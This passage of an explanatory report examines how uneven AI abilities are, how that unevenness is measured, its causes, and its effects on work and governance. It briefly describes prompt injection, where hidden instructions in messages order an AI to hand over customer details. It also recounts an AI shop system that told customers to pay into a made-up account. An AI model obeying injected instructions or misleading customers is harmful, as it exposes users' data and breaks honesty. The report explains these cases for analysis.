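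Anyone preparing for a particular danger, such as engineered viruses, should ask for a forecast of only the AI ability that would create it. The 2025 survey asked when AI could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the median forecaster got it wrong. A good forecast would have helped a health ministry. If the ministry had paid for more forecasters, they might still have been wrong, but somebody would have noticed the mistake within a year.

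Scenarios are most useful for finding questions that nobody has thought to ask. While writing about 2026, Kokotajlo had to decide what chatbots would say when millions of people asked them whether they had feelings. He guessed that companies would first train them to flatly deny it and that this wouldn't last, and he now considers the guess partly right. A survey in 2021 probably wouldn't have included that question. But scenarios are a poor source of probabilities, and a government that planned for only one would be preparing for events that almost certainly won't happen as described.

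Models like Davidson's help people see why they disagree. If one person expects the intermediate stages to last three years and another expects fifteen, they can use the model to check whether they differ about how hard the last tasks are or about how much AI will speed up research. The three-year figure itself deserves much less weight, since it depends on a distance that could be a factor of 10 or of 100 million.

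There is no evidence yet that any of these methods can predict, several years ahead, the order in which AI will gain abilities in different fields. The accurate forecasts for 2025 covered only one year and one kind of work. Kokotajlo's five-year forecast got the general stages right but missed AI's progress in mathematics. He might have done better by asking which problems companies could cheaply train a model on and which of the resulting skills they could sell. Forecasters could ask people who build AI systems those questions and check the answers within a year or two.

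## How uneven are today's AI systems, and what makes them uneven?

A forecast of which abilities AI will gain next has to start from how uneven its abilities are now. One measure is Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index, the spread of a model's results in human standard deviations.

Their worked example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tasks. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, the model scored 13.2. Human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model was (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99, standard deviations above them. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model scored 41 percent. People averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, so the model was 1.02 standard deviations below them.

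In symbols, the index is:

J = √(average of (z − z̄)²)

Here z is the scaled result on one task, capped at plus or minus 3, and z̄ is the average of z over all tasks. With only two tasks, J is half the difference between their z values.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

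Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tasks and was less uneven, because it improved most where its predecessor had been weakest. Google's best model went from well below the average person on these puzzles to above average in one generation, so any list of things AI can't do should say when it was written.

Part of the fall in the index comes from the tests' maximum scores. The AIME is marked out of 15, so the highest possible result in mathematics is 2.50, however capable the model is. The highest possible result on the puzzles is 1.57. A model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47 and would look less uneven than either Gemini model, however far ahead its mathematical ability had moved.

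The choice of human baseline matters as much. Morris and colleagues compare the models with experts on mathematics but with a general sample of people on the puzzles. Most adults would get very few AIME questions right, so both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics if they were compared with a general sample there too. The index would then be 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

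Morris and colleagues offer the two tasks only as an illustration, and two tasks can't show how uneven a model is in general. Ten mathematics contests would make either model look even, and adding a test of folding towels would make both look more uneven. One solution is to use psychologists' lists of mental abilities, which have only ten or twenty headings but may omit skills that people don't have. Lists of working skills are closer to what employers care about, but they are much longer. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The measured unevenness also depends on whether the model can use tools. The index compares an unaided model with unaided people, although both usually have a calculator and a search engine.

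### Marking AI like a school report

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which summarises more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, so a score of 100 would mean AGI.

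| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the abilities didn't become more even. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, because several abilities improved a lot while others didn't change. The two Gemini models became more even across two tasks, while the two GPT models became slightly less even across ten abilities. These results don't conflict, because they come from different models and scales, but whether AI appears to be becoming more even depends on which tasks or abilities are measured.

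Full marks mean only that a model has reached the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had ten out of ten in mathematics, so anything AI has proved since then would not raise its score. The checklist is good at finding weaknesses, but it can't measure how far a model's strengths exceed that level. It also deliberately leaves out physical skills. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes them in its trial indicators of AI ability, where manipulation and robotic intelligence are two of the nine areas.

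The equal weights are open to question too. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on storing memories. It would get nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent. If memory supports most of the other abilities, it should count for more than a tenth of the score.

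A harder problem is whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question. Asking a person to repeat a list of words after a delay tests their memory, but a language model may still have the list in its input, in which case the test measures copying.

### Gaps that people can't see

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They gave 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group realistic work, some with GPT-4 and some without. On tasks such as inventing and marketing a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of the work, finished it 25 percent faster and got much higher marks for quality.

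Another task was to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Both kinds of task are ordinary work for a consultant, and neither looks obviously harder for a machine.

The researchers deliberately chose a brand problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment didn't show how common such problems were, and far better models have since replaced GPT-4. But the experiment gave "jagged" a meaning that the index doesn't capture, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues were interested in gaps that people can't predict. A pocket calculator doesn't have such gaps, even though its abilities are extremely uneven, because people know what it can't do.

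Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that this unpredictability is the main problem for employers. A weaker system that fails predictably can be easier to use than a stronger one that fails at random, because people know when to check its work. They use the high jump as an analogy: if we know a jumper can clear two metres, we can predict the result at any height, but we can't if we know only that the jumper cleared 85 percent of past attempts, because we don't know how high the bar was.

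Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate how much each of almost 20,000 benchmark questions demanded of various mental abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then tested six AI systems from Google and OpenAI on the questions and estimated the highest demand each system could meet on each of eight abilities. Most questions need several abilities at once, and they assumed that a system's weakest ability does most to limit its result.

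All six systems had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, working out how to use things, and keeping track of objects. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was well ahead of the others at planning but hardly better at language.

The shared shape is informative because the two companies train their models separately. The size of the gaps between abilities is less certain. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a demand of 4 on one ability is as hard as a demand of 4 on another, so the shape depends partly on how they wrote the scales. The raw results are flatter than the profile. The systems correctly answered 59 percent of the questions that required factual knowledge and 46 percent of those that required tracking objects. The six systems included small or old models such as GPT-4o-mini,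 and none is among the best of late 2026.

### What the strongest models can do in late 2026

The newest models are very uneven even within a single test. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported how well language models controlled a simulated humanoid with two three-fingered hands. The models practised each of ten tasks five times, kept their notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes.

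OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed to play a given melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus, or fit a part onto a cart as a conveyor delivered it. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. Forty of Astra's successes came from the four tasks it always completed. But the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

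Tasks with real robots are harder for AI systems. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, and that each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot software, also found very fast progress on five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months.

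In software, AI models succeed less often as tasks get longer. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, while GPT-4 had the same success rate on tasks that take four minutes. Mythos succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about three hours.

The ratio between those two lengths gives a clue to how the models fail. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. The length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time is then always 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5). GPT-3 fitted this pattern. For GPT-4 and the leading models since, the ratio has been about 0.2, so they do somewhat better on long tasks than the formula predicts, but by a smaller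 margin than people, whose ratio is 0.04.

A worker with the human ratio who succeeded at 80 percent of three-hour tasks would still succeed at half of the tasks that take almost 80 hours. Mythos succeeded at half of the tasks that take 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues think the difference arises because people notice when something has gone wrong and change their approach. For example, they asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code but often filled the page with impossible positions, which they could have checked with a chess program that the code already used.

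AI's ability to do open-ended work, such as devising a business strategy, has been measured least. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which draws on expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI performs worse on such work than on tasks with checkable answers. That may well be right, but nobody can reliably measure AI's performance on work that can't be reliably marked. AISI suggests watching for AI wins in competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes.

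The interviews also show that expert lists of AI's weaknesses can become outdated. Most of the experts agreed that AI's failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming, but AI has since produced such insights, at least in mathematics.

### Scores that rise together

A model's results on one test are a good guide to its results on another, even though AI is so uneven. Playground compared 21 language models on 13 coding benchmarks and on its own index of robot control. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the models came in exactly the same order on both.

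Some of this correlation exists because language models control robots by writing code, so the two tests overlap. More of it may exist because newer models tend to be better at everything. Any two abilities that grow over the same period will be correlated, just as children with bigger feet tend to know more words. But the abilities also have a real common cause, since a larger model or a better training method usually improves many of them at once.

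All of this is compatible with jaggedness, because a correlation compares models with one another, while the jaggedness index compares each model with people. Suppose three models are 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above people in mathematics, and 3, 2.5 and 2 below people at laundry. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, because each rise of one standard deviation in mathematics comes with a rise of half a standard deviation in laundry. Yet all three models are very uneven, and the index rises from 2 for the weakest model to 2.5 for the strongest.

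Correlations between test scores don't depend on the average score on each test, and most of AI's unevenness is in those averages. Prunty and colleagues found that AI systems differed in overall ability, but nearly all had the same strengths and weaknesses. Among people, the averages can't be far apart, because the human average defines zero on every test. People who are used to judging other people therefore see that abilities go together in AI too, and assume that they also reach human level together.

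The general trend is good evidence that next year's model will be better at both laundry and mathematics, but it doesn't indicate which of the two is closer to human level.

A model's coding scores don't always predict how well it controls robots. Playground fitted a line to the models released before October 2026 and used it to predict newer models' robot control from their coding scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above the prediction and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 190 above, on an index where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of beating a rival. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was close to the line. Playground believes that some companies have started to train their models specifically for robots, though it acknowledges that its public results can't confirm this. If so, a model's strengths and weaknesses partly reflect what its developer chose to work on.

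### Skills that leave no record

Researchers have proposed many causes of unevenness, but the causes are hard to separate because mathematics has nearly every advantage for AI and running a household has almost none. People have written down a great deal of mathematics, a computer can check the answers, a problem usually fits on a page, nobody is trying to trick the solver, and the work isn't physical. Tasks with only some of these advantages provide more useful evidence.

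Mineault and colleagues explain this unevenness mainly by what training data contain. Models learn mostly from text, images and other traces that people leave behind, which record what people did but omit most of the thinking that led to it. A published proof doesn't include its author's decision to give up on another approach, and few people write down how they noticed that a colleague was upset. Mineault and colleagues use the term "cognitive dark matter" for abilities that leave little trace in such data. These include monitoring one's own thinking, flexibility, lifelong learning and emotional intelligence.

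They also found that these abilities were badly underrepresented in the tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with their leading models in late 2025. Developers improve what they measure, so this would help keep the gaps open. To learn whether missing data caused the gaps, someone would still have to supply the data and see whether they closed. Mineault and colleagues propose using recordings of eye movements, people thinking aloud, and brain activity. In small studies, training audio and video models on brain activity improved their performance on some tasks involving meaning and social understanding.

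The profile that Prunty and colleagues found only partly fits this explanation. AI systems were weak at planning and at handling objects, as it predicts, but social understanding was among their strongest abilities. Perhaps novels and online arguments contain more about other people's minds than Mineault and colleagues suggest. Or perhaps the tests overstate this ability. Prunty and colleagues warn that a model can pass a test about other people's beliefs by matching it to similar tests in its training data.

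Text rarely contains some of the knowledge a robot needs to lift a cooking pot. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, describes a simulated contest between four language models and software made specially for robots. One model recognised a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the instructions told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could follow this advice, but people seldom write such advice down because nobody needs it.

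### Answers that a computer can check

Toner and the experts in AISI's interviews emphasise a later stage of training called *reinforcement learning*. A developer gives a model the same problem many times, and a program checks each answer. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the correct ones. No person has to read the answers, so the developer can do this on an enormous scale.

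The method needs a reliable signal of success. That signal is very easy to get for a formal proof, or for code that has to pass tests. For a business strategy it may take years to arrive, and even then nobody can be sure the strategy caused the result. Toner's favourite example is planning a child's summer. Parents have to read reviews and fit together week-long camps, day camps and the plans of the child's friends. The task isn't intellectually demanding, but writing a program to score the result is hard.

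The timing supports this account, since mathematics and coding improved very quickly after developers got reinforcement learning to work. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may increase jaggedness by pushing models towards particular goals, and that broader data in the first stage of training may reduce it. They propose using the index to test this. A developer could measure a model before and after reinforcement learning, and the difference would be much better evidence than timing.

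Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation, however. Language models could hold a fluent conversation before this kind of training became important, although no program can check whether a conversation went well. And in the laundry test by Artificial Analysis, every model failed to get every piece into the drum, although a simulator can check that instantly. One reason may be that reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. If a model never gets a sock into the machine, there is nothing to reward. Partial credit can help, but then somebody has to decide which kinds of failure are closer to success.

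### Memory and unwritten knowledge

A language model's internal settings normally stop changing when its training ends. During a task, the model can use whatever is in its *context window*, the text and images it can take in at once, but it keeps nothing after the session unless other software saves it. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

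Developers work around this by giving models very large context windows, or by letting them save notes and search them later, which Reynolds describes as faking persistence. The robot test relied on such notes, and Astra's perfect scores on three tasks show that they can be good enough. But a model has to put what it has learned into words or code before saving it, whereas a person can learn to ride a bicycle without writing down how.

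Memory matters within a task too. 华尔街见闻 reports an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to put a block into a box. It succeeded in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement. Four layouts are very few, but this is how we'd expect a system to fail if it can't remember what it has just tried.

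Poor memory makes AI uneven because some jobs depend on memory much more than others. A mathematics problem contains nearly everything the solver needs, while an office manager in their third year is useful largely because of what they learned in the first two. Some experts AISI interviewed thought AI couldn't automate most mental work until models could keep learning after release.

Toner describes a related obstacle that better memory alone wouldn't remove. A model can read all of a programmer's code because it is already text, but other jobs depend on knowledge that is harder to collect. A colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown University works with several awkward computer systems and guidance documents, some of them out of date. The colleague also has to know who can approve an exception, whether to phone or email them, and how to stay on good terms with them. Very little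 of this is written anywhere. A company could perhaps collect it all for one university, but Toner expects it would have to start again for the next.

Toner argues this from experience, not measurement. The argument is plausible because it explains why a model might do badly at work that most people would consider easier than the work it does well. Researchers could test it by checking whether AI compares better with an employee in their first week than with one in their third year, since new employees lack the same knowledge.

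### Opponents and objects

An AI system can do a task well and still be unusable where somebody wants it to fail. Toner contrasts a scientist and a few students, who all want their AI to work, with a company whose AI reads messages from strangers. Those messages may contain hidden instructions, such as an order to give the sender a customer's details, which is called *prompt injection*. Military users face a more serious version of this problem because their opponents have money and time to spend on attacks.

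Average scores, the usual measure of ability, hide how vulnerable a system is to attack. A system that handles 999 out of 1,000 ordinary messages correctly scores very well, but an attacker can keep trying unusual messages until one works, then send that one repeatedly. The same system may therefore be above human level in a laboratory and below it at a bank's public help desk. Toner grants that models are becoming harder to trick but expects the differences between industries to remain large.

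The last cause on Toner's list is physical work, which most people would think of first. Some kinds are easier to automate than others. In materials science, laboratories can already mix some powders and liquids automatically and measure the results. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a workshop and then builds new ones when they don't quite fit. On one visit, Toner saw a takeaway container taped to the equipment. A senior colleague could advise on such an experiment by video call. Under some definitions, this is a "cognitive" task, but the advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

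AI performance also varies within physical work, as the robot tests show. In the October contest, the language models beat the specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at operations such as opening doors and pouring. In the test by Artificial Analysis, every task used the same simulated body, and the best model could play the piano perfectly but couldn't load laundry. Controlling a body is evidently less of an obstacle than handling an object that keeps changing. Piano keys are rigid and stay in place, while a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it, so the robot's plan may be out of date within a second.

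## What would a plateau of uneven near-human abilities look like?

A plateau could take two forms. In a *stalled plateau*, AI stops improving, and people use roughly the same systems for years. In a *lagging plateau*, AI's best abilities keep improving while its weakest stay below human level. Progress in late 2026 is fast, so a stalled plateau is hypothetical. A lagging plateau is partly observable, because AI now proves theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, while robots still struggle to load a washing machine. This unevenness may be too recent to call a plateau, but it has lasted long enough to have some measurable effects.

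Life would still change during a plateau. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes a stalled scenario in which the best models hardly improve after 2025, but companies keep building applications for them and more people use them. The paper compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Air travel kept growing long afterwards.

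Hobbs and colleagues assumed that, after a stall, the best systems of 2030 would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert four hours. Anthropic's Mythos could already do the same with 16-hour tasks in 2026, so a stall now would leave AI at a much higher level than the one they described.

### Eight fast tasks and two slow ones

Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, all of them necessary. AI makes eight of the tasks 20 times faster and doesn't change the other two. The eight tasks now take 24 minutes altogether, but the other two still take two hours. The whole job takes 2.4 hours instead of ten, so it is about 4.2 times faster.

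If AI did the eight tasks instantly, the job would still take two hours, so it can never become more than five times faster. In general, if tasks that used to take a fraction p of the time become s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It has an odd consequence for a lagging plateau, where AI improves most at the things it already does well:

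| What AI does | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| Makes eight tasks 20 times faster | 4.2 times |
| Makes the same eight tasks 200 times faster | 4.9 times |
| Makes nine tasks 20 times faster | 6.9 times |
| Makes all ten tasks 20 times faster | 20 times |

A tenfold improvement in what AI does best barely speeds up the job here, while help with the last task makes it almost three times as fast. AI could therefore make impressive advances in a field for years with little effect on the people who work in it, and then a single less impressive advance could transform their jobs.

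The calculation assumes that nobody can skip the slow tasks or do them less carefully. It also assumes that they make up a fifth of the job, but in some jobs they make up much less. Ethan Mollick, who helped to coin the phrase "jagged frontier", gives an example in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies, in two days. Traditional methods would have taken about 12 work-years.

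The AI couldn't open supplementary files or email other researchers to ask for unpublished data. The work therefore still needs an expert, but probably for very few hours, because these gaps accounted for less than 1 percent of the errors. If the remaining human tasks take 1 percent of the original time, the work can be done at most 100 times as fast, instead of five.

### More code, but not much more software

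Software is the best place to test this reasoning, because programmers use AI heavily and leave a record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active at the same point in the previous year.

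The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table compares developers' activity when using all three kinds of tool with their activity when using none.

| What the researchers counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
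| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The release figure excludes autonomous agents, which can't release software by themselves. With autocomplete and interactive agents alone, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases.

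Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. The key quantity is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of reviewers. The best fit was 0.25. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by:

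(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied the number of lines changed by 3.28. From that, the formula predicts 55 percent more files and, when repeated for each later stage, 9 percent more releases. The measured increases were 51 and 10 percent. The researchers chose the formula's two parameters to fit these figures, so the match isn't an independent test. But if the formula is right, the bottleneck is severe. Even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by less than 10 percent, about as much as autocomplete already has.

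Agents did better than this at most of the middle stages, probably because they also help with some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. As AI learns to do more stages, the bottleneck moves towards the finished product.

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt a new tool as they start a burst of work. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI. Their commits were 23 percent higher in the long run, compared with 109 percent for developers who adopted interactive agents, so bursts of work explain at most a modest part of the effect.

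A more serious objection is that releases differ in size. If developers now put twice as many improvements into each one, a count of releases would miss most of the gain. App store figures help a little. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025.

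The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to find and try them. AI could not remove that second limit by getting better at programming. The app figures cover only new apps, so they don't show whether existing programs have improved.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a medium-sized software company, seems to fit the bottleneck idea less well. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

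The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company also didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes. If human checking were a fixed bottleneck, output should not have doubled so easily.

But the company changed how it checked code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Managers had treated human review as necessary for most changes, then decided they needed less of it. The ten-task calculation leaves out this kind of decision.

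The result also conflicts less with the GitHub study than it seems to. Pull requests come in the middle of the process, where Demirer and colleagues also found large gains, and He and colleagues didn't measure whether customers received twice as much useful software. The share of changes that a company undoes is also a coarse measure of quality, because it misses code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

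AI may not have caused the whole increase either. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months, and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and could reflect better AI that the whole company used or something unrelated.

The two studies reached different conclusions about why the gains grow over time. This matters for a plateau because gains that come from experience could continue after models stop improving. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gained more after Anthropic released a better model, while early users of autocomplete, whose model hadn't changed, showed no similar increase. In the other study, He and colleagues found that developers gained more as they accumulated experience with AI, with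 no clear extra gain after new models appeared. Their comparison is imprecise because few developers were still working without AI by then.

If much of the gain comes from practice, output would keep rising for some time after AI stopped improving. It would level off sooner if nearly all of the gain comes from better models.

### What is left for people to do

In the ten-task job, the two tasks that AI does badly used to take 20 percent of a worker's time. After the other eight speed up, those two take 83 percent. Someone who became an accountant because they like working with figures might now spend most of the day persuading colleagues to send in their receipts.

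The effect on employment depends on demand. The company can now do the same amount of work with 24 percent of its staff. If lower prices lead customers to want 4.2 times as much, it will still need all of its staff. Radiology, for example, grew as a profession while machines learned to do one of its central tasks.

At the company that doubled its output, work moved from writing code to checking it. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers were officially responsible for more work without examining more of it closely.

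AI also led some people to resume work they had largely given up. Managers increased their own pull requests by about 86 percent when they started using AI, more than any other group, probably because they could now write code between meetings.

Some of the remaining human work has little to do with AI's weaknesses. In Mollick's example, if AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, researchers still have to recruit patients and wait for the results, and American regulators still require people to review the applications. These delays could continue even after AI has no scientific weaknesses left.

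The same AI can therefore change neighbouring fields at very different speeds. Even within the software company, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in codebases started in 2022 or later. In older codebases, the increase was 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

The differences between fields may be much larger. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated existing trends to 2030, assuming that progress slows. By then, AI would succeed about half the time at mathematics problems that take an expert 17 days, software tasks that take two days and simulated robot tasks that take one hour. These are illustrations more than forecasts, but they show how a mathematician and a warehouse worker could form very different impressions of AI during the same slowdown.

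### Why one success is weak evidence

Toner describes an AI system that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees in 2025. It sometimes told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When they asked for tungsten cubes, it sold the cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up the price. It also told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. An AI system can make these mistakes and still write good programs.

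The economist Joshua Gans has a mathematical model of the difficulty this creates for users. In Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answer at scattered points. Between two points it has to estimate, and its expected error is largest in the middle of the gap. If the gap has length L and the task is a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is:

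d × (L − d) ÷ L

The user can't see where the points are. Gans compares the AI to a bridge on which spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. The longer spans sag and are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the time on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If the points are scattered at random, the gap that users experience is, on average, twice as long as the average gap between points.

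Someone who considers spans longer than 6 metres too risky would be right not to cross the bridge, even though the engineer's average suggests it is safe. If they could see the pylons, they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Similarly, an AI that reliably indicated when it was unsure could be useful long before it was good enough to trust everywhere.

Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is much safer, but people crossing it still spend 80 percent of their time on the longer spans. Similarly, AI can improve at every task and remain just as uneven relative to its average ability.

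A user learns little from one success. In an invented example, an AI gives the right answer 99 percent of the time on short spans and 60 percent on long ones, and a user's task has a 20 percent chance of being on a short span. If the AI gets the task right, that chance rises only to 29 percent, and the next task may be on a different span.

Gans offers a theory without data, and its central result depends on how people build tests. The engineer goes wrong by counting each span once. A benchmark that sampled tasks in the same proportions as users do would give the right average. People who build benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, which AI does unusually well, so benchmarks probably do make AI look more reliable than it is in ordinary work. But developers also collect more training data on the tasks that people ask for most, which would make AI more reliable in ordinary work.

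Users can learn by experience where an AI is reliable. The model implies that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once, because a result on one task is weak evidence about dissimilar tasks. On a lagging plateau, users would also have to keep relearning where AI is reliable, since a new AI model might fix some of the failures they had learned to avoid. A stalled plateau would at least give them time to find out what their AI can do.

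### Dangerous abilities before broad ones

Poor reliability gives people only limited protection from AI. A bank can't let an AI system control its customers' accounts if the system makes a serious mistake once in a hundred times. But a criminal can use a system whose attacks fail 99 times in a hundred, if each attempt is cheap. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is more than 99 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

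AI could become dangerously good at hacking long before it is broadly competent. Hacking happens entirely on computers, and it is often easy to check whether an attack has worked, so the training methods that improved AI's programming also suit hacking. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, AI exceeded expectations most on the hacking benchmark.

The calculation makes attackers look stronger than they are. Their attempts aren't independent, because a defender who notices one can block the others. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses first. Attackers have bottlenecks too. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, so AI that handles objects poorly can't do the whole job. But that bottleneck gives little protection against someone who has the practical skills and lacks only the knowledge.

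Governments have to write rules before they know which abilities will come next. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that public bodies should choose rules that would work whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. One suggestion is to set "if-then" triggers in advance, so that stricter access controls or an independent review would follow automatically if AI gains a specified ability or a certain kind of incident occurs.

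Such a rule suits a lagging plateau because it doesn't depend on AI reaching human level at everything. But someone still has to detect the ability, and a few tests can miss a dangerous ability as easily as they can miss a weakness. Xavier proposes the framework but doesn't test it on a real institution.

### Speed, shape and sudden jumps

Most published scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new "AI winter", a period of disappointment and little progress, to an intelligence explosion.

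Hobbs and colleagues also base their scenarios on the speed of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, but they add variants in which AI has different strengths and weaknesses. They score AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In the stalled scenario, the 2030 scores are the same as those for late 2024.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Progress slows | Progress continues | "Forgetful AI" | "Digital-only AI" | Progress accelerates |
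|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

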